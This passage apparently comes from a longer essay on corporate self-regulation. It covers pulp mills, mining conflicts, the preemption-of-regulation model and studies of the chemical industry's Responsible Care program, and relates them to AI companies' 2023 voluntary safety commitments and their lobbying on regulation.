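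A good reputation can also lead a company's neighbors to defend it. Greenpeace considered a campaign against one mill but moved on to easier targets after local people reacted with hostility. Environmental groups backed another company's plan to clean up a contaminated site, which helped it settle with regulators and, its manager said, saved millions of dollars. Gunningham and colleagues present such goodwill as a reward for treating people well. One manager compared it to a "positive bank account" that a mill can draw on when something goes wrong. This goodwill can protect a company even when its own carelessness caused the problem.

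Neighbors mostly asked for relief from what they could smell or see. Odor was usually their highest priority, but regulators, who looked for demonstrable damage to health or ecosystems, often ranked it low, and the condensers did not protect anyone's health. Dioxin was the exception, but only after chemists developed ways to detect it at very low levels and people learned from publicity that it was toxic. Gunningham and colleagues think that without that publicity the discovery would have been a small footnote in an obscure scientific journal.

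Even visible harm may not be enough to make a firm respond to public disapproval. One Canadian mill left unsightly waste drying on the riverbank and ignored a local group that strongly criticized it. The company said the environmental effect was minimal, and regulators agreed. The company was also confident that the group lacked the political or legal leverage to do it much damage.

### What community conflict costs a mine

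When local people have leverage, they can impose large costs on a firm. Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, studied 50 mining projects with long or escalating community conflicts. They also held 45 confidential interviews, mostly with people at mining, oil and gas companies, including finance, legal and sustainability staff. Protesters blockaded half of the projects. Fifteen conflicts ended with the project's suspension or abandonment, and 21 involved at least one death.

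Lost production from delays was the most frequent cost. Several interviewees said that conflict could cost a mine with a construction budget of $3 billion to $5 billion roughly $20 million a week in net present value, which discounts future income because it arrives later. The researchers checked this figure against the published accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay in 2010 added $750 million to the cost of the project, also roughly $20 million a week.

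| What happened | Cost reported by Franks and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Conflict stopped early exploration work | About $10,000 a day |
| Conflict put a drilling program on stand-by | Up to $50,000 a day |
| Conflict shut down a few power lines and halted an entire operation | $750,000 a day |
| Conflict delayed a major mine | Roughly $20 million a week |
| Developers did not go ahead with the Esquel project in Argentina | $379 million written off, and $1.33 billion in projected reserves forgone |
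| Anglo American redesigned its Quellaveco project in Peru | Estimated cost rose from $3.3 billion to $5 billion |

Some costs, such as managers' time, are harder to see. One company assumed that mine managers would spend 5% of their time on risks involving local people and other outsiders, but at a subsidiary in one Asia-Pacific country the figure was as high as 50%. Another company examined about a dozen projects and attributed more than $6 billion in costs over two years to "nontechnical" risks, a category that included permit delays and national politics as well as community conflict. Companies generally did not add up such costs across their operations, so managers may have been underestimating *L*, the loss that disapproval can cause, and a loss they don't know about can't deter them.

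The timing of a conflict affected what communities could win. Conflicts that arose while a company was still planning or building a mine accounted for a disproportionate share of the suspensions and abandonments. Once a mine was running, the company had already paid to build it, and both the company and the government had more reason to defend it. Early protest was therefore more likely to make a company withdraw or fundamentally redesign a project, while later protest tended to produce adjustments or social programs that compensated people for damage without reducing it.

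Here too, the cost to the firm came partly through the law. In the Indian state then called Orissa, people protested for years against a bauxite mine planned by a subsidiary of Vedanta Resources. The national government revoked the project's environmental permits in 2010, and Vedanta's shares fell by around 10%. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the mine could proceed only with the support of the village councils in the area, and all 12 councils rejected it.

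Franks and colleagues chose cases that were already serious and had information available, so their figures show how large *L* can be once people fight a project, but not how often people fight. Many of the figures are interviewees' estimates, and several interviewees said that better numbers would help community-relations staff make their case to senior management. A high cost also doesn't guarantee better conduct. One company had added a 50% margin to a project's construction budget to cover delays from community conflict, and the researchers warn that companies may become adept at budgeting for conflict without addressing its causes.

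### The firm's calculation

Consider a firm that is deciding whether to pay for a precaution, such as an odor system. If it goes without, a lapse will follow, and the firm may suffer for it. Let *c* be the cost of the precaution and *L* the loss if people with leverage turn against the firm. Let *q* be the chance that somebody notices the lapse and traces it to the firm, and *s* the chance that somebody with leverage then acts. A firm that looks only to its own interest takes the precaution if

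*c* < *q* × *s* × *L*.

This is the earlier condition for keeping a promise, with *c* in place of *G*, *q* in place of *p*, and *s* in place of the old *q*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the precaution costs $10 million, *s* is 0.5 and *L* is $40 million. If the harm is a stench over the town, *q* might be 0.9. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $18 million, so the firm pays for the precaution. If the harm is a colorless chemical in the groundwater, *q* might be 0.05. The expected loss is then $1 million, so the firm does nothing. It would act on the hidden harm only if *L* exceeded $400 million.

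The inequality does not include the amount of harm. It gives the same result for an unpleasant smell and a chemical that causes cancer if *q*, *s* and *L* are the same. More serious harm may well provoke a stronger reaction, but only after somebody has discovered it.

The example also assumes that the lapse is certain to happen. That is reasonable for a mill that smells every day, but a storage tank without a safety valve may never burst. If the visible lapse had only a one-in-ten chance, the expected loss would fall from $18 million to $1.8 million, and the firm would skip the precaution even though everyone would notice the accident. Fear of disapproval is therefore a weaker safeguard against rare disasters than against daily nuisances, unless a disaster raises *L* enough to make up for its rarity.

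A firm can also spend money to lower *s*. Some of the pulp mills tried to buy off objections by offering the town better drinking water, or ran public relations campaigns in local schools. Suppose the firm with the smell could reduce *s* from 0.5 to 0.2 by spending $2 million on goodwill. Its expected loss would fall to $7.2 million, for a total cost of $9.2 million. That is less than the $10 million precaution, so the firm would spend on goodwill instead and the smell would remain.

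Governments can raise *q* and *s* by law. The US Toxics Release Inventory requires firms to publish estimates of their emissions of potentially hazardous chemicals, and Gunningham and colleagues credit it with creating strong incentives to use less of them. In the example, a disclosure rule that raised *q* for the hidden chemical from 0.05 to 0.6 would raise the expected loss to $12 million, and the firm would act. New Zealand's right to object similarly raised *s*. In both cases the public applied the pressure, but a law gave people the information or leverage they needed.

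### When the harm is larger than the firm

*L* has a ceiling, because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how people and companies behave when they are "judgment proof", meaning that they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. In its example, someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000 has the same reason to be careful as someone who might owe only $30,000.

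His larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident there could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that it should not build, and may also spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

Shavell's model makes the second problem precise. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, and *a*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending. Let *H* be the harm from an accident, and *W* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

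*x* + *a*(*x*) × *H*.

Suppose that the firm is liable for any accident it causes, has no insurance and cares only about its average outcome. If *W* is smaller than *H*, it instead minimizes

*x* + *a*(*x*) × *W*.

So the firm behaves as if the harm were no larger than its own assets. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident at the utility would cause $5 billion in harm, and that better training would cost $20 million and cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The training would prevent an average of $50 million in harm, well above its cost. But the utility has only $100 million in assets to lose, so the training would save it an average of just $1 million, and it does not pay for the training.

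The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took less than proper care. Paying for the training would then free the utility from liability, saving it 2% of its assets rather than 1%. Some firms will take proper care under this rule even though they could not pay for the full harm. The utility would not, since the $2 million it would save is still far less than the $20 million the training costs.

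Voluntary insurance does not close the gap. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considers requiring insurance for anyone who takes part in a dangerous activity. This requirement tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but it weakens the incentive to take care if they cannot. It may also keep out people with few assets who should have been allowed to take part.

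Shavell was writing about legal liability, but the ceiling applies to lost public approval too, because boycotts and canceled contracts can at most destroy a firm. For a large company, the ceiling is too high to matter in most disputes, but it matters in a catastrophe, which the public has the most reason to want the company to take care to avoid.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating two problems that legal scholars long treated as one. The "disappearing defendant" escapes detection, which means a low *q* in the precaution inequality. The judgment-proof defendant is caught but cannot pay, which caps *L*. Disclosure can raise *q* but does not lift the cap on *L*, and compulsory insurance can put more money at stake without revealing who caused the harm.

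### Truckers and small manufacturers

Pollution is harder to trace to a particular truck than to a pulp mill, which is large, stays in one place and has a smell anyone can locate. California's air regulator estimated in 2008 that diesel trucks caused 4,500 excess deaths a year in the state, but a person with heart or lung disease cannot trace the illness to any one company's exhaust. Thornton and colleagues chose to study trucking because they expected social pressure to be weak there.

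In 2006, the researchers interviewed officials at 16 small and medium-sized trucking companies, eight in California and eight in Texas, with between four and 363 trucks each. No law required the companies to buy cleaner trucks, which could cost $150,000 each, or to fit pollution controls to old engines for $10,000 to $25,000 a truck. The researchers estimated each company's emissions from six factors: the fuel it used, the age and maintenance of its trucks, and how fast, how far and how long they ran, including idling.

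Emissions varied more than twentyfold between trucking companies, and some companies went beyond compliance. But economics explained most of the variation. For example, some companies served customers that made newer trucks worth buying, and many monitored highway speeds closely to control costs. Social pressure had "little if any effect". The sample is small and the data are partly self-reported, although the researchers asked detailed follow-up questions and could often see the trucks in the yard.

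UPS bought and tested 50 hybrid delivery trucks though no law required it to, and Walmart and FedEx also took considerable voluntary steps. These companies had famous names to protect, so public disapproval could hurt them more than it could hurt lesser-known companies.

Politicians were slow to regulate old trucks. Forcing them off the road would have ruined small businesses in nearly every congressional district, so Congress did not require it, and environmental groups did not press for it. California finally adopted rules in December 2008 that required owners to retrofit or replace older trucks, with deadlines running to 2020.

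Small manufacturers stay in one place, as pulp mills do, but Lynch-Wood and Williamson (2015) found that social license pressures on them were generally weak. Traditional regulation remained essential for getting these firms to do anything about the environment. For *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, the researchers interviewed owners and managers of 110 manufacturers between 2004 and 2009. All the firms had fewer than 250 employees, and most were in the West Midlands of England. The interviews covered mostly one region and only firms that agreed to take part, so the exact balance between social pressure and regulation may differ elsewhere. Yet small and medium-sized firms together produce around 64% of industrial pollution, according to an estimate Lynch-Wood and Williamson cite.

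Some of the 110 firms did respond to pressure from outsiders. These outsiders usually wanted a particular problem fixed because it affected them directly, and they had little interest in the firm's wider effect on the environment. The firms typically made a cheap, simple change that dealt with the complaint.

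## How voluntary commitments affect the demand for regulation

Small manufacturers reduced their pollution mainly because the law required it. Larger companies can often afford to act before a law is passed, and some do so hoping to avoid one.

In a March 1993 paper that Vanclay quotes, Mark Goyder, who directed the Tomorrow's Company inquiry, wrote that a community unhappy with what business is doing may decide to regulate. He argued that initiatives by business strengthen its licence to operate, and that good measures of the results help a company "show what it is achieving and thus avoid regulation". Herbert Phillips, technical director of an association of appliance makers, said more bluntly that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government."

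The chemical industry reasoned similarly about Responsible Care. Its American trade association said it created the program partly to avoid costly government intervention, according to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Fred Webber, a former president of the association, called the program "the industry's franchise to operate".

The AI executives who ask for trust treat good conduct as a reason not to legislate. In Goyder's and Phillips's accounts, the possibility of legislation gives companies a reason to behave well. If they are right, a government that rules out a law also removes one of the main reasons for good conduct.

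### A model of preemption

Economists call this strategy the preemption of regulation, meaning voluntary action that removes the demand for a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in a law and economics journal in 2000) models it using the example of pollution. The model is also meant to apply to advertising limits, safety standards and the rules of financial exchanges.

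The model has three stages. In the first, firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. In the second, citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the government sets a requirement. In the third, the firms produce and sell their goods under any resulting rules.

Campaigning is expensive because citizens have to learn how the pollution affects them, find allies, agree on a demand and then lobby against the industry. Let *V* be the amount of pollution that firms cut voluntarily, *T* the total they would have to cut after a successful campaign, *b* the value to citizens of each unit cut, and *K* the cost of the campaign. Citizens stay out of politics if

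*b* × (*T* − *V*) ≤ *K*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a law would require firms to cut 100 units, that each unit cut is worth $1 million to citizens, and that a campaign for the law costs $30 million. If the firms do nothing, citizens gain $100 million from the law, or $70 million after paying for the campaign. If the firms voluntarily cut 70 units, a campaign could win only another 30, worth the same $30 million it would cost. Citizens then gain nothing by campaigning, so no law passes. They still gain $70 million from the voluntary cuts, and the firms avoid the cost of cutting the last 30 units.

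So far the citizens are no worse off, but Maxwell and colleagues find that they are better off, because *T* rises when firms volunteer. Citizens who already have cleaner air lobby less hard, and firms that have already made the cheap cuts fight harder against the expensive ones. The law therefore adds less than it otherwise would, but the reduction is smaller than the amount firms volunteered, so the total rises.

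Suppose that every eight units volunteered raise *T* by one. Volunteering 70 units is then no longer enough to prevent a campaign. The firms have to volunteer 80, because a campaign would now bring the total to 110. The remaining 30 units are again worth exactly what it costs to win them. Citizens gain $80 million without campaigning. This result requires that lobbying by one side does little to change how effective the other side's lobbying is.

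The cost of a campaign has a less obvious effect. The table continues the example, leaving out what the firms spend on lobbying.

| Cost of a campaign | Units the firms volunteer | Does a law follow? | Citizens' gain after campaign costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more | 0 | No | $0 |
| $30 million | 80 | No | $80 million |
| $12.5 million | 100 | No | $100 million |
| $10 million | 0 | Yes, for 100 units | $90 million |

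When a campaign costs too much to be a credible threat, the firms make no voluntary cuts. As campaigns become cheaper, the firms volunteer larger cuts, up to a point. At a cost of $10 million, they would have to cut about 103 units to prevent a campaign, which is more than the law would demand if they did nothing. They therefore stop making voluntary cuts and accept the law, and citizens must pay for a campaign they previously did not need. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should be cautious about subsidizing consumer groups' political work, but note that a subsidy can help when the cost would otherwise keep citizens from campaigning at all.

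"Better off" also means only better off than after a lobbying battle. In the model, that battle produces a weaker law than is best for society, because each citizen is tempted to leave the lobbying to others, and citizens outnumber firms.

### Evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested whether a stronger threat of regulation leads companies to make more voluntary cuts in pollution, using data on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in the United States. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although the chemicals were unregulated at the time. The researchers measured the threat in each state by the share of residents who belonged to two environmental groups, the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with a larger share of members had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. The researchers allowed for the possibility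 that pollution itself affects how many people join.

Fear of a law is one possible explanation for the cuts, but managers may also have wanted to satisfy investors or avoid embarrassment. Another researcher found that reporting firms lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day in 1989 when the government published the first company reports under the Toxics Release Inventory. No comparable figures exist from before 1987, so releases may already have been falling. The comparison between states shows that firms cut more where a law may have seemed more likely, but it does not show that the cuts prevented any law.

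### When the promise can be broken

Maxwell and colleagues' favorable result depends on the assumption that the voluntary cuts are binding. A firm might build them into its equipment, for example, or sell an environmental group the legal right to decide how the firm logs a forest. They also allow for a firm whose advertising ties its image so closely to the cuts that it cannot back out.

Suppose instead that the firms volunteer 80 units, wait until the campaigners have disbanded, and then cut back to 50. A new campaign could win about 56 more units. If it still cost $30 million, citizens would campaign again, and cutting back would have been a mistake for the firms. But if public anger had faded and a campaign now cost $60 million, citizens would not campaign, and they would lose the 30 units the firms had withdrawn.

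Thomas Lyon, one of the model's three creators, writes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, that if voluntary action proves insufficient, activists can still press for a law with the political resources they have saved. Activists can save money for later, but public attention after a disaster is harder to save. They also have to notice that voluntary action is falling short.

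A pulp mill that has installed an odor system has already paid most of the cost and gains little by removing it. An AI company that promises to test its models before release must pay for new tests with each model, often when a rival is about to release its own. Its promise is therefore much closer to a revocable commitment, and the favorable result may not hold for it.

### Why companies make promises together

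One company's mistake can damage its competitors. Researchers found in 1985 that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more stock value than the company making the recall. Customers and regulators often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they punish the whole industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King call this shared risk a commons problem, by analogy with a fishery that every boat has a reason to overfish.

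Barnett and King studied the American chemical industry before and after the disaster at Bhopal, India, in December 1984. Gas from a Union Carbide plant killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Insurers became reluctant to cover chemical operations, including some that posed no hazard to the public. The industry's trade association soon began work on Responsible Care and required its members to take part from 1990.

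The study covers 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000, and 92 accidents that injured or killed someone. It excludes Bhopal because that accident was so extreme. For each accident, Barnett and King compared the firms' stock prices over the next five days with the prices they would have expected had the accident not happened. The firms responsible lost an average of 1% of their value.

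After Bhopal, an accident at one firm hurt other firms' stock prices more than it would have before, but this effect shrank after Responsible Care began. The results also suggest that accidents at member firms came to do less harm to the rest of the industry. Stock prices are a reasonable measure because they fall when investors expect costly new rules or lost customers. But memories of Bhopal may have faded during the 1990s anyway, and it is hard to separate that from the program's effect by comparing prices over time.

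The program could have helped the industry without making plants safer. Members organized thousands of plant tours, and the trade association spent millions of dollars on advertising. Barnett and King note that a self-regulatory body can also reduce the threat to an industry by coordinating its lobbying.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to act together, but each also has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose ten equal firms must each voluntarily cut eight units to prevent a campaign for regulation. Nine do so, but the tenth does nothing, so citizens campaign, and the resulting law requires every firm to cut about four units more than it already does. The nine must then cut about 12 units each, while the tenth cuts only about four, half of what it would have cut by joining in.

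Every firm can see this in advance, so firms acting separately volunteer less than they would together. Maxwell and colleagues find that some voluntary action can survive when the required effort is small and each firm knows that its own refusal would lead to legislation. To encourage more voluntary action, they propose letting competitors agree on pollution cuts without risking prosecution under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals.

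### Do promises weaken support for a law?

Citizens in the model compare costs and benefits and hold out until the firms have offered enough, but real people may settle for less. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

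The result for activists and officials is the most troubling, because they have more reason than most voters to know how a modest program differs from a strict law. This result also weakens the model's favorable conclusion. In the example, firms had to volunteer at least 70 of the 100 units because citizens would not settle for less. If 20 units and a good announcement are enough to make people lose interest in a law, citizens can end up much worse off than if they had campaigned.

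Malhotra and colleagues provide direct evidence that voluntary action can weaken demand for rules, a link that the study of toxic releases did not test. Their experiment cannot show how often this happens in real politics, where opponents of an industry can explain what its program leaves out. Wanting a law less is also not necessarily a mistake once firms have dealt with part of the problem.

Voluntary action can also encourage stricter regulation. Lyon's main example is DuPont, then the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to halve production by 1999. After new evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs by 1999. By June 1990 governments had amended the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and observers widely credited DuPont's promise with encouraging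 them.

DuPont had a commercial reason to welcome the stricter rule. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, and the company was well ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes. Its promise also showed governments that a phase-out would be cheaper than they had thought. Lyon contrasts an industry that acts together to prevent a law with a firm that acts alone and then benefits when the law forces its competitors to follow. By this reasoning, an AI company with unusually strict safety practices might sincerely want a law and also expect to profit from it.

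### The 2023 AI commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a set of safety promises to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, made similar promises that September. The promises included having people attack the models to look for dangerous behavior, protecting the models from theft, and publishing reports on what the models can do and where they fail.

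The promises in the September list, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, are meant to be temporary. Companies intend to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and one of their stated purposes is to help "advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Nvidia signed them three years before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that no new laws were needed.

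The expiry clause has no deadline. If Congress never passes a law, the promises remain in place, and a company that prefers them to a law loses nothing if Congress delays. It is also unclear whether a state law would count as regulation "covering substantially the same issues", or who would decide. The companies also only "intend" the promises to last that long, so they are free to change their minds.

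Lyon's account of earlier government programs gives another reason for caution. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax but gave up after fierce resistance. It then offered companies subsidies and voluntary programs to save energy. Lyon argues that governments usually turn to such programs when they can't get anything stronger, and that companies have more reason to fight a stronger proposal if they expect a voluntary program in its place.

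The 2023 promises led to a short-lived rule. That October, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What the companies have lobbied for

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. In March 2025 the company also asked the White House to give companies relief from state AI rules in exchange for working voluntarily with the federal government.

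In American law, "preemption" also refers to a federal rule that displaces state rules, and several AI companies have wanted one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety standard to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That August, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in backing, to support candidates who favor a single national framework over separate state laws. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. Meta set up separate funds to influence state politics.

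Anthropic's Amodei, by contrast, publicly opposed the ten-year ban and called for a national transparency standard. In September 2025, the company endorsed SB 53, a California bill that required the largest developers to publish their safety plans. The bill became law that month.

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Six days later, Altman said at Dreamforce that the world should trust AI companies to do the right thing. These views are compatible, since a company might want a law and ask for trust until it arrives. Chris Lehane's joint standards, to be built "with or without government support", could fill a gap before legislation or make legislation seem less urgent. Whatever Lehane intends, efforts that every major company joined reduced demand for regulation the most in the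 experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

### Groundwork or substitute

There is a good case that the promises lay the groundwork for a law. Legislators cannot easily require a safety test that nobody has tried, and voluntary testing lets companies and outside researchers find out which tests work. Companies that already pay for testing also have a reason to want their competitors to pay for it. Even the wish for one national law is reasonable in itself, because 50 sets of state rules could cost a great deal without making anyone safer.

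On the less generous reading, the promises substitute for regulation. They calm the public while companies lobby against state laws, and if a national law passes, it requires little more than the companies already do. The ban proposed in 2025 fits this reading best, since it would have blocked state laws for ten years before anyone knew whether Congress would act.

General statements in favor of regulation do little to separate the two readings, because a company can make them without taking on any obligation. Its response to a particular bill is better evidence, especially if the bill would make the company's own promises enforceable. Anthropic's support for SB 53 favors the groundwork reading, although the law may also have suited Anthropic because it already published the kind of plans the law requires. OpenAI's response to the same legislative effort was more ambiguous. In August 2025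 it asked California's governor to treat a company as complying with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code is backed by a law, but an agreement with a federal agency might be just another voluntary commitment.

Changes in the strength of the promises over time also help show why companies made them. A company that made promises to prevent a law has less reason to keep them once a law becomes unlikely, whereas one that is preparing for a law, or that believes in the precautions, should keep them through a change of government. A single weakened promise would not settle the matter, since companies also revise their practices when they learn that a test does not work. If several companies strengthened their promises when legislators paid attention and weakened them when legislators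 lost interest, the promises would be much harder to explain as groundwork for a law.

How much OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory rules would constrain the company depends on the details of the bill it eventually supports. If the bill lets a regulator reject a company's safety case and delay a release, OpenAI will have asked for a constraint that it cannot cancel alone. If the bill displaces state laws and requires only the reports that companies already publish, the rules would still be mandatory, but OpenAI would face fewer outside constraints than before.

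## What industry codes without penalties achieved

A voluntary program that weakens demand for a law may still be worth having if it makes companies behave better. Usually nobody can tell whether it does. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety program, is an exception. Chemical plants had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory whether or not their owners had joined, so researchers could compare members with non-members over many years.

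### What members promised

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the program that the industry's trade association created in response. Industry polls had found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

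The association's members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, and every company had to adopt it to remain a member. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, the prevention of leaks and explosions, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products, and emergency planning with neighbors.

The codes specified which procedures companies had to set up but not what those procedures had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could meet that requirement by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

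Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was partly due to antitrust law, which limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on each other.

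Members had also promised to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and only 17% of those, or about one in ten of the facilities called, answered every question.

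The original program met none of the five conditions for oversight. The industry wrote the standard, each company supplied the information and judged itself, bad results carried no penalty, and a company could leave by resigning from the association.

The code's defenders thought it could work without penalties. Chief executives of leading companies could embarrass the laggards at private meetings. Managers might come to see a plant's neighbors as part of their job, and companies could teach each other cheaper ways to prevent waste. Critics expected careless companies to join to hide their poor performance. King and Lenox compare membership to a smoke screen, because outsiders find it harder to pick out the careless companies when careful ones are members too. If the defenders were right, members' emissions should have fallen faster than those of similar non-members.

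### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox tested this on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, using their reported releases from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

A plain total of the pounds released would have treated all chemicals as equally dangerous. King and Lenox instead weighted each chemical by the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit, and calculated

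relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A positive result meant a facility was dirtier than others of its size and type. A company's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by their size.

Large companies, companies that specialized in chemicals, and companies with well-known names were more likely to join. (The researchers measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognized its name or brands.) These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join, as were companies in dirtier branches of the industry.

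Members also improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant in King and Lenox's fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself before and after it joins or leaves the program. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so the model had few such changes to compare. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming the program did harm, but are more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

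The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, and the decline sped up after 1990. But members kept improving at about their earlier pace, and the faster progress came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so it is hard to credit the program with the change.

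### The problem of self-selection

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary program, so members may differ from non-members before the program has any effect. This self-selection can make a useless program look either harmful or successful.

Suppose 100 companies of equal size could join a program that has no effect on emissions. Half have old equipment and cut their emissions by 2% a year, while the other half have modern equipment and cut theirs by 6%. Forty companies with old equipment join, hoping membership will protect them from criticism, and ten with modern equipment join too. Members then cut their emissions by an average of 2.8% a year and non-members by 5.2%, so the program seems to slow progress by 2.4 percentage points. If 40 modern companies and ten old ones had joined instead, the same program would seem to speed it up by 2.4 points.

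A researcher who knew the age of each company's equipment could compare companies with equipment of similar age, but outsiders often can't see the differences that matter. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for what economists call an instrument, a factor that made a company more likely to join but did not affect how easily a particular plant could reduce its pollution.

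They give the example of a company with one plant in New Jersey and another in Louisiana. If regulators or politicians press the company to clean up in New Jersey, joining the program takes less extra work, because the company already has to do some of what membership requires. The Louisiana plant then becomes more likely to belong to a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If the program works, Louisiana plants whose sister plants face such pressure should become cleaner than those whose sister plants do not.

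In the numerical example, suppose that half of the companies face pressure at a plant elsewhere, whatever the age of their equipment. Of these, 70% join, compared with 30% of the rest. If the program does nothing, both halves cut their emissions by an average of 4% a year. If it adds one percentage point a year for members, the averages are 4.7% and 4.3%. The researcher recovers the program's effect by dividing the difference in progress by the difference in membership:

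(4.7 − 4.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.3) = 1 percentage point a year.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used other instruments, including whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. The New Jersey comparison depends on the assumption that pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect a plant in Louisiana. If engineers learn something in New Jersey that makes it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana, that assumption fails and the method gives the wrong answer. Statistical checks did not reject the instruments, but such checks cannot prove that they are valid.

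In the version they published in 2013, the two economists examined data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of reductions.

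The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier version with 2,735 plants, the main estimate of membership's effect on pollution per employee was close to zero, with a margin of error from a 2% cut to a 12% increase. The increase therefore depends on the sample and method, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

The earlier version also shows how much self-selection can mislead. The estimated link between membership and pollution per employee was at least about four times as large before the correction for self-selection as after it, because most of the apparent harm came from the kind of company that joined.

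Gamper-Rabindran and Finger think some companies used membership as a substitute for cleaning up. The dirtiest plants did somewhat better in the program than cleaner ones, possibly because other members pressed them to improve or showed them how.

### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same economists found a much better result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital.

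Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But member plants also differed from the others in size and in how hazardous their work was. To correct for self-selection, the researchers used the share of a company's toxic releases that the law classed as hazardous air pollutants. A company with a large share had to install expensive controls whether or not it joined, so keeping the program's pollution promises cost it little extra. The researchers argue that equipment for cleaning exhaust gases does not prevent falls or explosions, so the share should affect accidents only by making companies more likely to join.

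The table shows how many accidents they estimate that member plants would have had with and without the program.

| Type of accident | Without the program, per 100 plants a year | With the program, per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Leaks, fires and explosions, and accidents linked to breaches of safety rules that the codes also covered | 6.70 | 0.95 |
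| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The first row implies that the program prevented 69% of accidents. That result is significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual standard, and the effect on fatal accidents is not statistically significant.

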